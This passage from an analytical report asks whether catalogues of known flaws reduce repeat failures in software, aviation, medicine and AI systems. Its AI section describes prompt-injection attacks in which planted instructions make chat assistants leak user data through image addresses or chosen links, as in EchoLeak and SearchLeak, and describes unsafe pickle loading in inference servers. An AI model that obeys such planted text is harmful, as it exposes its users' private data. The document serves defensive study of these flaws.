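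However, the Top 25, like OWASP's ranking, shows only relative importance, so it would stay the same if programmers made every weakness half as common. Counts of flaws are also a poor measure, because the amount of software grows. Suppose programmers write a million database queries in one year and make a dangerous mistake in 1% of them, creating 10,000 flaws. If they later write three million and make the mistake in 0.5%, they create 15,000 flaws, even though their error rate has halved.

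The Top 25 therefore shows that two decades of CWE have not eliminated these weaknesses, and MITRE's own *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* says that "recurring weaknesses remain". The list doesn't rule out that CWE has had some effect, because nobody counts the mistakes that programmers avoided.

### Removing a class of flaw from Android

Google's experience with memory-safety flaws in Android is a clearer case of prevention. In these flaws, a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, as in a buffer overflow. In C and C++, avoiding them is largely up to the programmer. The compiler for Rust, a newer programming language, rejects most code that could contain them.

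From 2019, Google focused on writing new code in memory-safe languages. It left much of the old code in place, expecting its flaws to become rarer as people found and fixed them. According to The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*, memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% in 2025.

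A share can fall because other flaws increase, so the absolute numbers matter more. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 memory-safety flaws in Android in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024, a drop of at least 77%. If these counts and the percentages describe the same records, Android had about 70 other flaws in 2019 and perhaps as many as 158 in 2024. Total flaws would still have fallen, from about 293 to at most 208, but by a much smaller proportion.

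Vander Stoep also compares Rust directly with C and C++. Google's historical rate for C and C++ is about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines. In about five million lines of Rust, the company had found one flaw, or 0.2 per million lines, and fixed it before release. One flaw is a tiny sample, but even the usual 95% upper limit for that count, about 5.6 flaws or 1.1 per million lines, is around 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

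The figures come from Google, and the comparison isn't perfectly fair, because researchers have had less time to search the Rust code. Rust also wasn't Google's only protection. The one flaw Google found would have been impossible to exploit on devices that used Android's hardened memory allocator, which surrounds large blocks of memory with areas that programs can't access. Even so, it is hard to think of another explanation for a difference this large.

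CWE listed memory-safety errors long before 2019, and Android's programmers could have looked them up, but these errors still made up three quarters of Android's vulnerabilities that year. The difference afterwards was that the compiler checked for them every time. Classification was still useful, because Google had to sort its vulnerabilities by type to learn that one type dominated.

Rust's time savings probably helped too, since a safeguard is much easier to adopt when it saves time than when it slows everyone down. Google's developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and Rust changes spent 25% less time in review.

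### Does publishing flaws help attackers?

Attackers can also use a public record to find flaws to exploit. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) searched data from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before they were publicly disclosed. After disclosure, the number of attacks on these flaws rose by up to 100,000 times.

The same study contains an argument against secrecy. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before anyone disclosed the flaws, while the victims had no patch or warning. However, the 18 flaws are an unusual group because attackers had found all of them independently. Disclosure might do more harm when no attacker knows about a flaw, since attackers could otherwise never learn of it.

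Arora's group studied attackers as well as vendors, starting with *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004). *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) counted attacks on honeypots, which are decoy computers. Releasing a patch for a previously secret flaw caused a temporary spike in attacks, while releasing one for a flaw that was already public reduced them. A patch can reveal a flaw because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Honeypots mostly record indiscriminate attacks, so the study may have missed careful attackers who choose their victims.

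Attackers had exploited under 4% of known flaws, according to CISA's 2021 directive, *BOD 22-01*. Of the flaws they exploited, they used 42% on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days, which implies that attackers exploit at most about 3% of all known flaws within four weeks. More recently, the security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

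Speed matters because the median repair time is 174 days, which leaves plenty of time for an attacker who starts in the first week. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a 15-month study. For about nine of those months, attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them, and defenders were ahead in the other six. Publishing exploit code, a working program for using a flaw, could help either side, depending on the timing.

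Timing is especially difficult when several companies' products share a flaw. Lin, Hassan and Adams found that the median gap between the first and last vendor's patch ranged from 35 days to more than a year. The first patch gives attackers a clue while slower vendors' customers are still exposed.

The objection is therefore a good reason to delay publishing the details of a new flaw until a patch is ready, and to withhold exploit code for longer. It gives little reason to stop keeping catalogues, because the KEV catalogue lists only flaws that some attackers already use, and CWE describes types of mistake that any competent attacker knows.

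### What aviation gained from reporting

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted crews to report such near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that can suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all send reports. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter for more information, and they then remove any identifying details. They add reports to a public database, alert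 whoever can fix an urgent hazard, and publish a monthly bulletin.

The law gives people a reason to report. The FAA can't use a report as evidence in enforcement, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it may still record it, but it will waive the fine or suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence
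- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years
- the person can prove that they reported the event to NASA within 10 days.

These rules probably lead to many more reports, but they also skew which events people report. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude and fears punishment has more reason to file than one who noticed a confusing sign. NASA warns that users can't infer from the database how common a problem is. If it holds 300 reports of some error in a year, at least 300 such errors probably happened, but the real number could be 400 or 40,000. A rise in reports might mean that people made more errors or that they were more willing to report them.

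For the same reason, nobody can use the number of reports to show that the system reduced accidents. It is easier to find hazards that someone fixed after a report than to say how many crashes those fixes prevented.

The strongest claims concern the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed in 1997. It aimed to cut the risk of dying on a US commercial flight by 80% in ten years. The team studied accidents to find what went wrong at each step, listed possible remedies, and scored them by how much risk they would remove and how feasible they were. Members then agreed to carry out the best ones and tracked whether they had. Later the team also used flight recorder data and voluntary reports that airlines shared.

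The FAA says that fatality risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and it credits the team's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". For instance, the team promoted improved terrain warning systems, which alert a crew flying towards a mountain, as the TWA crew was in 1974. But engineers had been developing these systems before the team existed, and the FAA made them compulsory on airliners by 2005.

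There was no comparison group, and fatal airline accidents are so rare that a few can change the rate greatly. Two crashes in 1996, the year before the team formed, killed 340 people, so some improvement was likely whatever anyone did. The team plausibly contributed, because its members chose remedies for the main causes of death and adopted them, but no one can say how much of the 83% improvement it caused.

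A more recent accident shows that good records aren't enough. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. In existing data on the airport, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US crashes, then found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Nobody with the authority to move the helicopter route had acted on these records, and the FAA closed the route only after the collision.

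### Why medicine has less to show

Hospitals copied aviation's approach, with disappointing results so far. The most thorough review, Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey's *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* (2015), found 43 studies. Eight compared incident reporting with other ways of detecting errors, and didn't provide strong evidence that reporting was better. The other 35 looked at what changed after incidents were reported. Some hospitals had altered a procedure or a piece of equipment, but there was little evidence that patients did better, or that managers had dealt with underlying causes such as how they organised the work.

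The lack of evidence could partly reflect how hard the question is to study. Organizations usually introduce reporting systems alongside other safety measures, and many hospitals have no reliable count of the harm they cause.

Incident reports can't supply that count. Sari and colleagues (2007) compared one English hospital's reporting system with a detailed review of 1,006 patients' records. The review found harmful incidents in 110 admissions, and the reporting system had picked up six of these, or about 5%. Suppose a hospital cuts harmful incidents from 100 one year to 50 the next, while staff become more willing to report and the share they report rises from 5% to 10%. The hospital will receive five reports in both years, so the reports won't show the improvement.

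Newer work finds the same weakness in the investigations that hospitals carry out after serious incidents. *How Much of Root Cause Analysis Translates into Improved Patient Safety* (Martin-Delgado, Martínez-García and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 studies of these investigations. Only two could establish, even to some extent, that the investigations had made patients safer. The review concludes that they are useful for finding causes but not for putting effective remedies in place. Nearly half of the studies named the recommendations as the main weakness. For example, reminding staff to be careful does not change the conditions that led to an error.

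Potassium chloride is an encouraging exception. Doctors use it diluted, but injecting the concentrated form can stop a patient's heart, and hospitals kept it on wards in vials that looked like harmless ones. In 1998 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, reported on its review of ten deaths from wrongly given potassium chloride. Eight involved direct infusion of the concentrate, and in every case its availability on the ward had contributed. The commission advised hospitals to keep the concentrate off wards, and made this one of its safety goals from 2003. Nobody can measure how many deaths this prevented, since hospitals mostly chose which deaths to report. But there is much stronger reason to expect removal to work than a reminder, because staff can't pick up a vial by mistake if it isn't on the ward.

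### Conditions for success

The cases differ most in what happened after someone recorded a failure:

| Case | Was there a remedy that worked? | Did someone have to act? | Did it work without people remembering? | Could anyone measure failures independently of reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEV catalogue in federal agencies | Yes, usually a patch | Yes, by a deadline | Yes, once installed | Yes, by scanning for unpatched systems |
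| CWE's advice on SQL injection | Yes | Usually not | Only where programming tools enforced it | No |
| Rust in Android | Yes | Google set the policy for its own code | Yes | Partly, from flaws that researchers found |
| Commercial Aviation Safety Team | Often | Members agreed to, and the FAA required some changes | In part, for example through terrain warnings | Yes, because investigators examine every fatal crash |
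| Potassium chloride | Yes | Yes, from 2003, to keep accreditation | Yes | Poorly |
| Hospital incident reporting in general | Often not | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |

A catalogue can reduce failures only if there is a working remedy, and prompt injection has no complete one. Having a remedy isn't enough, though. SQL injection has one, but thousands of separate teams each have to apply it, and most face no deadline. Google could change the language for a whole product, and a hospital could clear its wards once. In both cases a few people made the decision, and everyone else was protected without having to read anything.

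Independent measurement didn't prevent failures by itself, but without it people can't tell which remedies to keep. Aviation has an advantage that other fields will struggle to copy, because airliner crashes are always noticed. Hospitals can miss most of the harm they cause, and a company may never notice that an intruder has read its data.

The value of protecting people who report failures is harder to assess. Protection clearly mattered in aviation, where the person who made a mistake was often the only witness. Android's improvement didn't depend on it, because researchers could find flaws in the code without anyone admitting a mistake. Protection is probably most valuable when the only people who know the important facts could be punished for revealing them.

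## Do AI failures recur after they have been catalogued?

Developers have repeated at least two well-documented flaws in product after product, sometimes years after a public catalogue described them. A repeat can happen because nobody had written an entry, the developers hadn't read it, they knew about the flaw and left it unfixed, or the known remedy doesn't work reliably. Writing more entries helps only if an entry was missing. Public accounts of a flaw usually give dates and fixes but rarely include what the developers had read, so explaining a repeat takes some guesswork.

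### Chat assistants that leak data through images

EchoLeak sent data out of Copilot inside a web address that the browser loaded automatically, as it would load a picture. Researchers had been finding this flaw in chat assistants since 2023.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported the flaw in Microsoft's Bing Chat on 8 April 2023. An attacker could use a comment or an advertisement on a web page to steal other data from the same page. According to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, Microsoft had fixed the flaw by 15 June, apparently in part with a browser rule that allowed images only from a few trusted sites.

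Anthropic took two weeks to fix the same flaw in its assistant Claude that July. According to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*, the fix stopped Claude from loading pictures until the user clicked "Show Image".

OpenAI was slower to act. It received Rehberger's report about ChatGPT in April 2023 and at first marked it "won't fix", according to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*. The flaw was already public, because Willison (2023) had linked to Roman Samoilenko's demonstration of it that month. OpenAI added a defence in December, when ChatGPT's web version began checking with an OpenAI server whether each picture's address was safe. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reports that the check was incomplete. Rehberger tried 36 addresses, one for each letter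 and digit, and nine got through, which was enough to leak some text one character at a time. The iPhone app didn't have the check yet.

Developers could read about the flaw in a catalogue by 16 October 2023, when OWASP published version 1.1 of its LLM list. The list describes a web page with instructions for a model to insert an image whose address contains a summary of the user's conversation. MITRE didn't add its ATLAS entry until April 2025, so a team that relied on ATLAS alone would have found nothing specific about the flaw for two years.

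The flaw kept recurring, and Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* records that Microsoft had to fix it again in a second product. When GitHub, which Microsoft owns, fixed it in a coding assistant in June 2024, Willison listed Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM among the earlier cases. The later cases in the table come mainly from Willison's running list, with two others from The Hacker News (2026) and Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026).

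| Date | Product | How the data or request got out | Likely reason for the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | GitHub Copilot Chat | It loaded pictures from untrusted sites | Entry unread or not applied |
| First half of 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | A trusted Microsoft service passed the data on | Incomplete remedy |
| September 2025 | Salesforce Agentforce | The list of trusted sites included an expired domain, which researchers registered | Remedy poorly maintained |
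| November 2025 | Google Antigravity, a coding tool | It loaded outside pictures | Known; Google reportedly called it intended behaviour |
| January 2026 | Superhuman, an email app | The list of trusted sites included one where an attacker could create a form to collect data | Incomplete remedy |
| May 2026 | ChatGPT | It fetched pictures from a page it had just summarised, mainly a phishing risk | Known since 2023, still partly open |
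| May 2026 | Microsoft Copilot Cowork | The agent could email its own user without approval, and those emails loaded outside pictures | Remedy not applied to a new feature |
| June 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot (SearchLeak) | The picture loaded before the filter acted, and Bing passed the data on | Incomplete remedy |

SearchLeak is the most telling repeat because it happened in the same product as EchoLeak, a year later. When a user clicked a link to Microsoft's own site, instructions in the link made Copilot search the user's mailbox and write a picture address containing, for example, the title of an email with a security code in it. Microsoft's filter for making such pictures harmless ran only after Copilot had finished its answer, and by then the browser had already requested the picture. A browser rule should still have blocked the attacker's site, but it allowed requests to Bing, whose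 image search then fetched the attacker's address.

Microsoft must have known about this kind of leak, since it had been fixing examples since 2023. The team responsible for Copilot's search page may not have known the details, but the product already had two defences against the leak. Those defences had gaps, which explain the failure better than a missing or unread catalogue entry does.

In four of the table's eight cases, data leaked through a site that the product trusted. A list of trusted sites works only if no site on it will store or forward data for a stranger, and large companies' sites offer many services that do. A catalogue entry with the advice "restrict images to trusted sites" would not have prevented these four leaks. Varonis more usefully advises checking the list for any site that fetches web addresses that users supply.

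Other safeguards acted too late. PromptArmor found that in Notion's AI writing tool, the browser requested the picture whether or not the user accepted the AI's edit, so asking for approval did not stop the data from leaving.

Developers can reliably close this route by not loading external images, but there is no such remedy for prompt injection itself. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection by adapting their attacks to each defence. Most of their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

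Attackers can also steal data when pictures are blocked. In July 2026 Willison described an attack on Claude's tool for reading web pages. Anthropic had stopped the tool from visiting addresses the model made up, but the tool could still follow links on pages it had read. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter, and Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by choosing which links to follow. Anthropic then removed the tool's ability to follow such links.

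Rehberger had used pictures to leak text from ChatGPT letter by letter in 2023. A developer who had learned only "block outside pictures" from that case would have missed the new version. A more general rule, that private data must not influence which outside address a program contacts, covers both.

There are some signs of learning. In 2023 an attacker needed only to fool Bing Chat, while SearchLeak depended on three separate flaws. But Microsoft learned about the Bing Chat flaw from Rehberger's report, so this progress isn't clear evidence that catalogues helped. MITRE also graded the method as only "demonstrated" in its July 2026 data, so the recurring problem was a flaw that researchers found, not a documented harm.

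### Unsafe loading of serialised data

Programs often save complex data or send it to other programs by serialising it, which means turning it into a string of bytes that can be rebuilt later. Python's usual format for this, pickle, can include instructions that run during the rebuilding. Anyone who can supply the data can run their own code on the computer that rebuilds it.

CWE has listed this weakness, deserialisation of untrusted data, as CWE-502 since 2006. ATLAS has had an entry for unsafe AI artifacts, such as malicious model files, since May 2021. MITRE grades that technique "realised".

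Machine learning developers nevertheless used pickle for years to share models. In 2022 Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared models, introduced a safer file format called safetensors. A safetensors file contains only the model's numbers and a plain description of how to arrange them, so loading it doesn't run any code from the file. Using safetensors is better than scanning pickle files for malicious code because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. But safetensors can't reveal a backdoor hidden in the numbers, and it protects only model files.

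The same weakness then turned up in how AI programs exchange messages. In 2024 researchers at Oligo Security found that Llama Stack, Meta's software for building and running applications on its language models, used pickle to rebuild messages received over a network without checking who had sent them. Meta fixed the flaw that October. Oligo then searched other inference frameworks, the programs that run trained models and answer requests, and found nearly identical code in several. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ, after the ZeroMQ messaging library that all of them used.

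| Date of fix | Software | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data |
| May 2025 | vLLM | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| May 2025 | NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that the sender holds a secret key |
| June 2025 | Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle with a safer format |
| Incomplete when Oligo published | SGLang | Made partial fixes |
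| None when Oligo published | Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | Left the flaw in place |

The flaw spread because developers copied code. SGLang's vulnerable file opens with a note that its developers adapted it from vLLM, and Modular borrowed from both. When Meta fixed the first case, the catalogue entry, CWE-502, was 18 years old, and safe alternatives to pickle already existed. The most likely explanation is that the developers didn't connect the entry with the line they were copying. That line called a ZeroMQ function that received a message and unpickled it in one step, but whose name doesn't include the word "pickle". Oligo says that documentation rarely warns about such functions.

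The CVE record for the first case could not have helped much. It named Llama Stack, so someone running vLLM had no reason to look at it. Security tools that match CVE records to a list of installed components would probably miss the link too, because a copied file isn't listed as a separate component. Seven months passed between Meta's fix and vLLM's. The Hacker News (2025) also gives two severity scores for Meta's flaw, 6.3 and 9.3, and a busy team that saw only the lower one might reasonably have put off fixing it.

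In Sarathi-Serve and SGLang, by contrast, Oligo had identified the flaw, and SGLang's maintainers had acknowledged it. Sarathi-Serve is a research project, which may explain why nobody fixed the flaw there. Oligo warns that such flaws can persist without CVE numbers, so users may never hear of them.

Meta and Modular made the stronger repairs by removing the unsafe step. NVIDIA restricted access to it, which fails if an attacker obtains the key. According to The Hacker News, developers also addressed the issue in pyzmq, the library through which Python programs use ZeroMQ. That may protect future projects better than another catalogue entry would, because programmers have to use the library but may never read CWE.

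Oligo sells a product that detects this kind of attack. It reports demonstrations, not attacks on real victims. It found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some clearly belonging to working inference servers, but this doesn't establish how many had the flaw.

### Why counting incidents doesn't settle the question

Two flaws that came back don't show that catalogues are useless, since nobody counts the repeats that an entry prevented. Changes in the total number of AI incidents can't show whether catalogues prevent failures either.

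One problem is that they have no denominator. An incident database records failures but not how many systems were running or how much people used them. Suppose that a database receives 40 reports about some kind of assistant in one year and 60 the next, while the number of companies using such an assistant triples from 1,000 to 3,000. Reports have risen by half, but the rate has fallen:

40 / 1,000 = 4%, then 60 / 3,000 = 2%

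The rate of reported failures has halved. If each company used its assistant four times as much in the second year, the rate per task would have fallen to an eighth of its earlier level.

This still assumes that people report the same share of failures each year. If they reported 20% of failures in the first year, the 40 reports stood for 200 failures, or 20 per 100 companies. The result for the second year depends on what happened to that share:

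| Share reported in the second year | Actual failures | Failures per 100 companies | Change from the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 3.3 | Down by five sixths |
| 20% | 300 | 10 | Halved |
| 10% | 600 | 20 | None |
| 5% | 1,200 | 40 | Doubled |

In general, if r₁ and r₂ are the shares reported in the two years, the real failure rate changes by a factor of

(60 / 40) × (1 / 3) × (r₁ / r₂) = 0.5 × r₁ / r₂

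The apparent improvement disappears if the share of failures reported halves, and reporting could easily change by that much. A new law, a news story or a better monitoring system might increase reporting, while companies that fear lawsuits might report less.

The totals also depend on the people who collect incidents. The AI Incident Database held 962 incidents in March 2025, based on 4,743 reports. *From Incidents to Insights* notes that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted only one. If one of the busiest volunteers had stopped, the total would have grown more slowly without AI becoming any safer. Sidhu and colleagues report that the database has a leaderboard to encourage submissions.

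Rehberger's blog is the largest single source in the Agent Incident Registry. In August 2025 Rehberger published a report every day on flaws in AI tools, so a chart of disclosures for that month would partly reflect one researcher's publishing schedule. When Kumar and colleagues removed the ten largest sources to test their influence, the share of records with realised harm rose from 24% to 40% among generative systems that acted. They also point out that people seldom report a safeguard that worked, so the registry can't be used to judge whether safeguards are effective.

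News coverage is also selective, because journalists prefer new or dramatic events. Li and colleagues warn that their 499 incidents probably don't represent the real frequency of harms from generative AI.

Counting rules can hide how often a failure recurs. If an editor files later cases as variants of the first, a flaw that recurs in ten products could add only one incident to the total. Other rules inflate the total. An AI-generated explanation in OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes the attack as "directly causing harm", although Varonis describes only its own demonstration.

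### What a convincing study would look like

Nobody appears to have published a study that directly measures whether using a catalogue reduces AI incidents. Sidhu and colleagues review work that uses incident data to find causes, patterns and trends, but none of it compares failures with and without a catalogue.

The closest evidence is about what people learn from these catalogues. *From Incidents to Insights* cites a study by Feffer and colleagues, who used the AI Incident Database in an undergraduate machine learning course. Afterwards, the students understood AI harms better and felt more urgency about them. Whether they later built safer products is unknown.

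A staggered introduction would give much stronger evidence. Several companies could agree to add a catalogue review to their development process and use a lottery to decide which product teams start now and which start six months later. Every team would eventually take part, which should make the lottery easier to accept. During those six months, better models and new laws would affect both groups about equally.

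Suppose that 30% of products in each group have at least one known flaw at the start. After six months the figure is 12% among teams that use the catalogue and 21% among those still waiting. The first group improved by 18 percentage points, but the waiting group improved by 9 without the review, so the estimated effect is

(30 − 12) − (30 − 21) = 9 percentage points

Independent testers would have to measure the flaws, because a team that studies past incidents may also become better at noticing and reporting its own. If the researchers counted reports instead, a successful catalogue could look harmful. The teams would also have to avoid sharing what they learned, or the waiting group would benefit too.

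Serious incidents are too rare to be a practical measure in most studies of whether a catalogue prevents failures. If 5% of products had a serious incident each year and the catalogue halved that rate, a simple comparison would need about 900 products in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the study instead measured known flaws, and the catalogue cut the share of products with one from 30% to 15%, about 120 products in each group would be enough.

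Researchers could test repeatedly for known flaws without requiring companies to change how they work. They could build a fixed set of tests from catalogue entries and run it on every major release of many products. One test might check whether an assistant contacts an outside address after reading planted text. Recording passes as well as failures would supply the missing denominator for failure rates, and researchers could see whether each flaw became rarer after its entry appeared.

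A fall in failures after a catalogue entry is published could have other causes, such as news coverage of the same flaw. Comparing flaws that were catalogued early with similar ones catalogued late would help. For instance, if teams that follow ATLAS were no better than others at preventing image leaks before April 2025 but became better afterwards, the ATLAS entry would be a plausible reason. Testers should also keep some variations of each test secret, because a developer could otherwise pass by blocking the exact wording of a published test.

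Open-source software would be easier to study, since its old code is still available. Researchers could count how often developers added unsafe uses of pickle to machine learning projects each year, per million lines of new code, much as Google did for memory-safety flaws in Android. They could then check whether the rate changed after a catalogue entry, a warning in the documentation or a change to a library's default behaviour. They would need to treat copied code separately, because projects that copy the same mistake haven't made it independently.

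Finally, when a known flaw recurs, investigators could ask the company whether its developers had seen the catalogue entry, whether they had tried the recommended remedy and, if so, why it failed. The answers would be imperfect, because people may misremember or protect themselves. But two or three extra questions on an incident form would provide information that is missing from nearly every case of the image leak.
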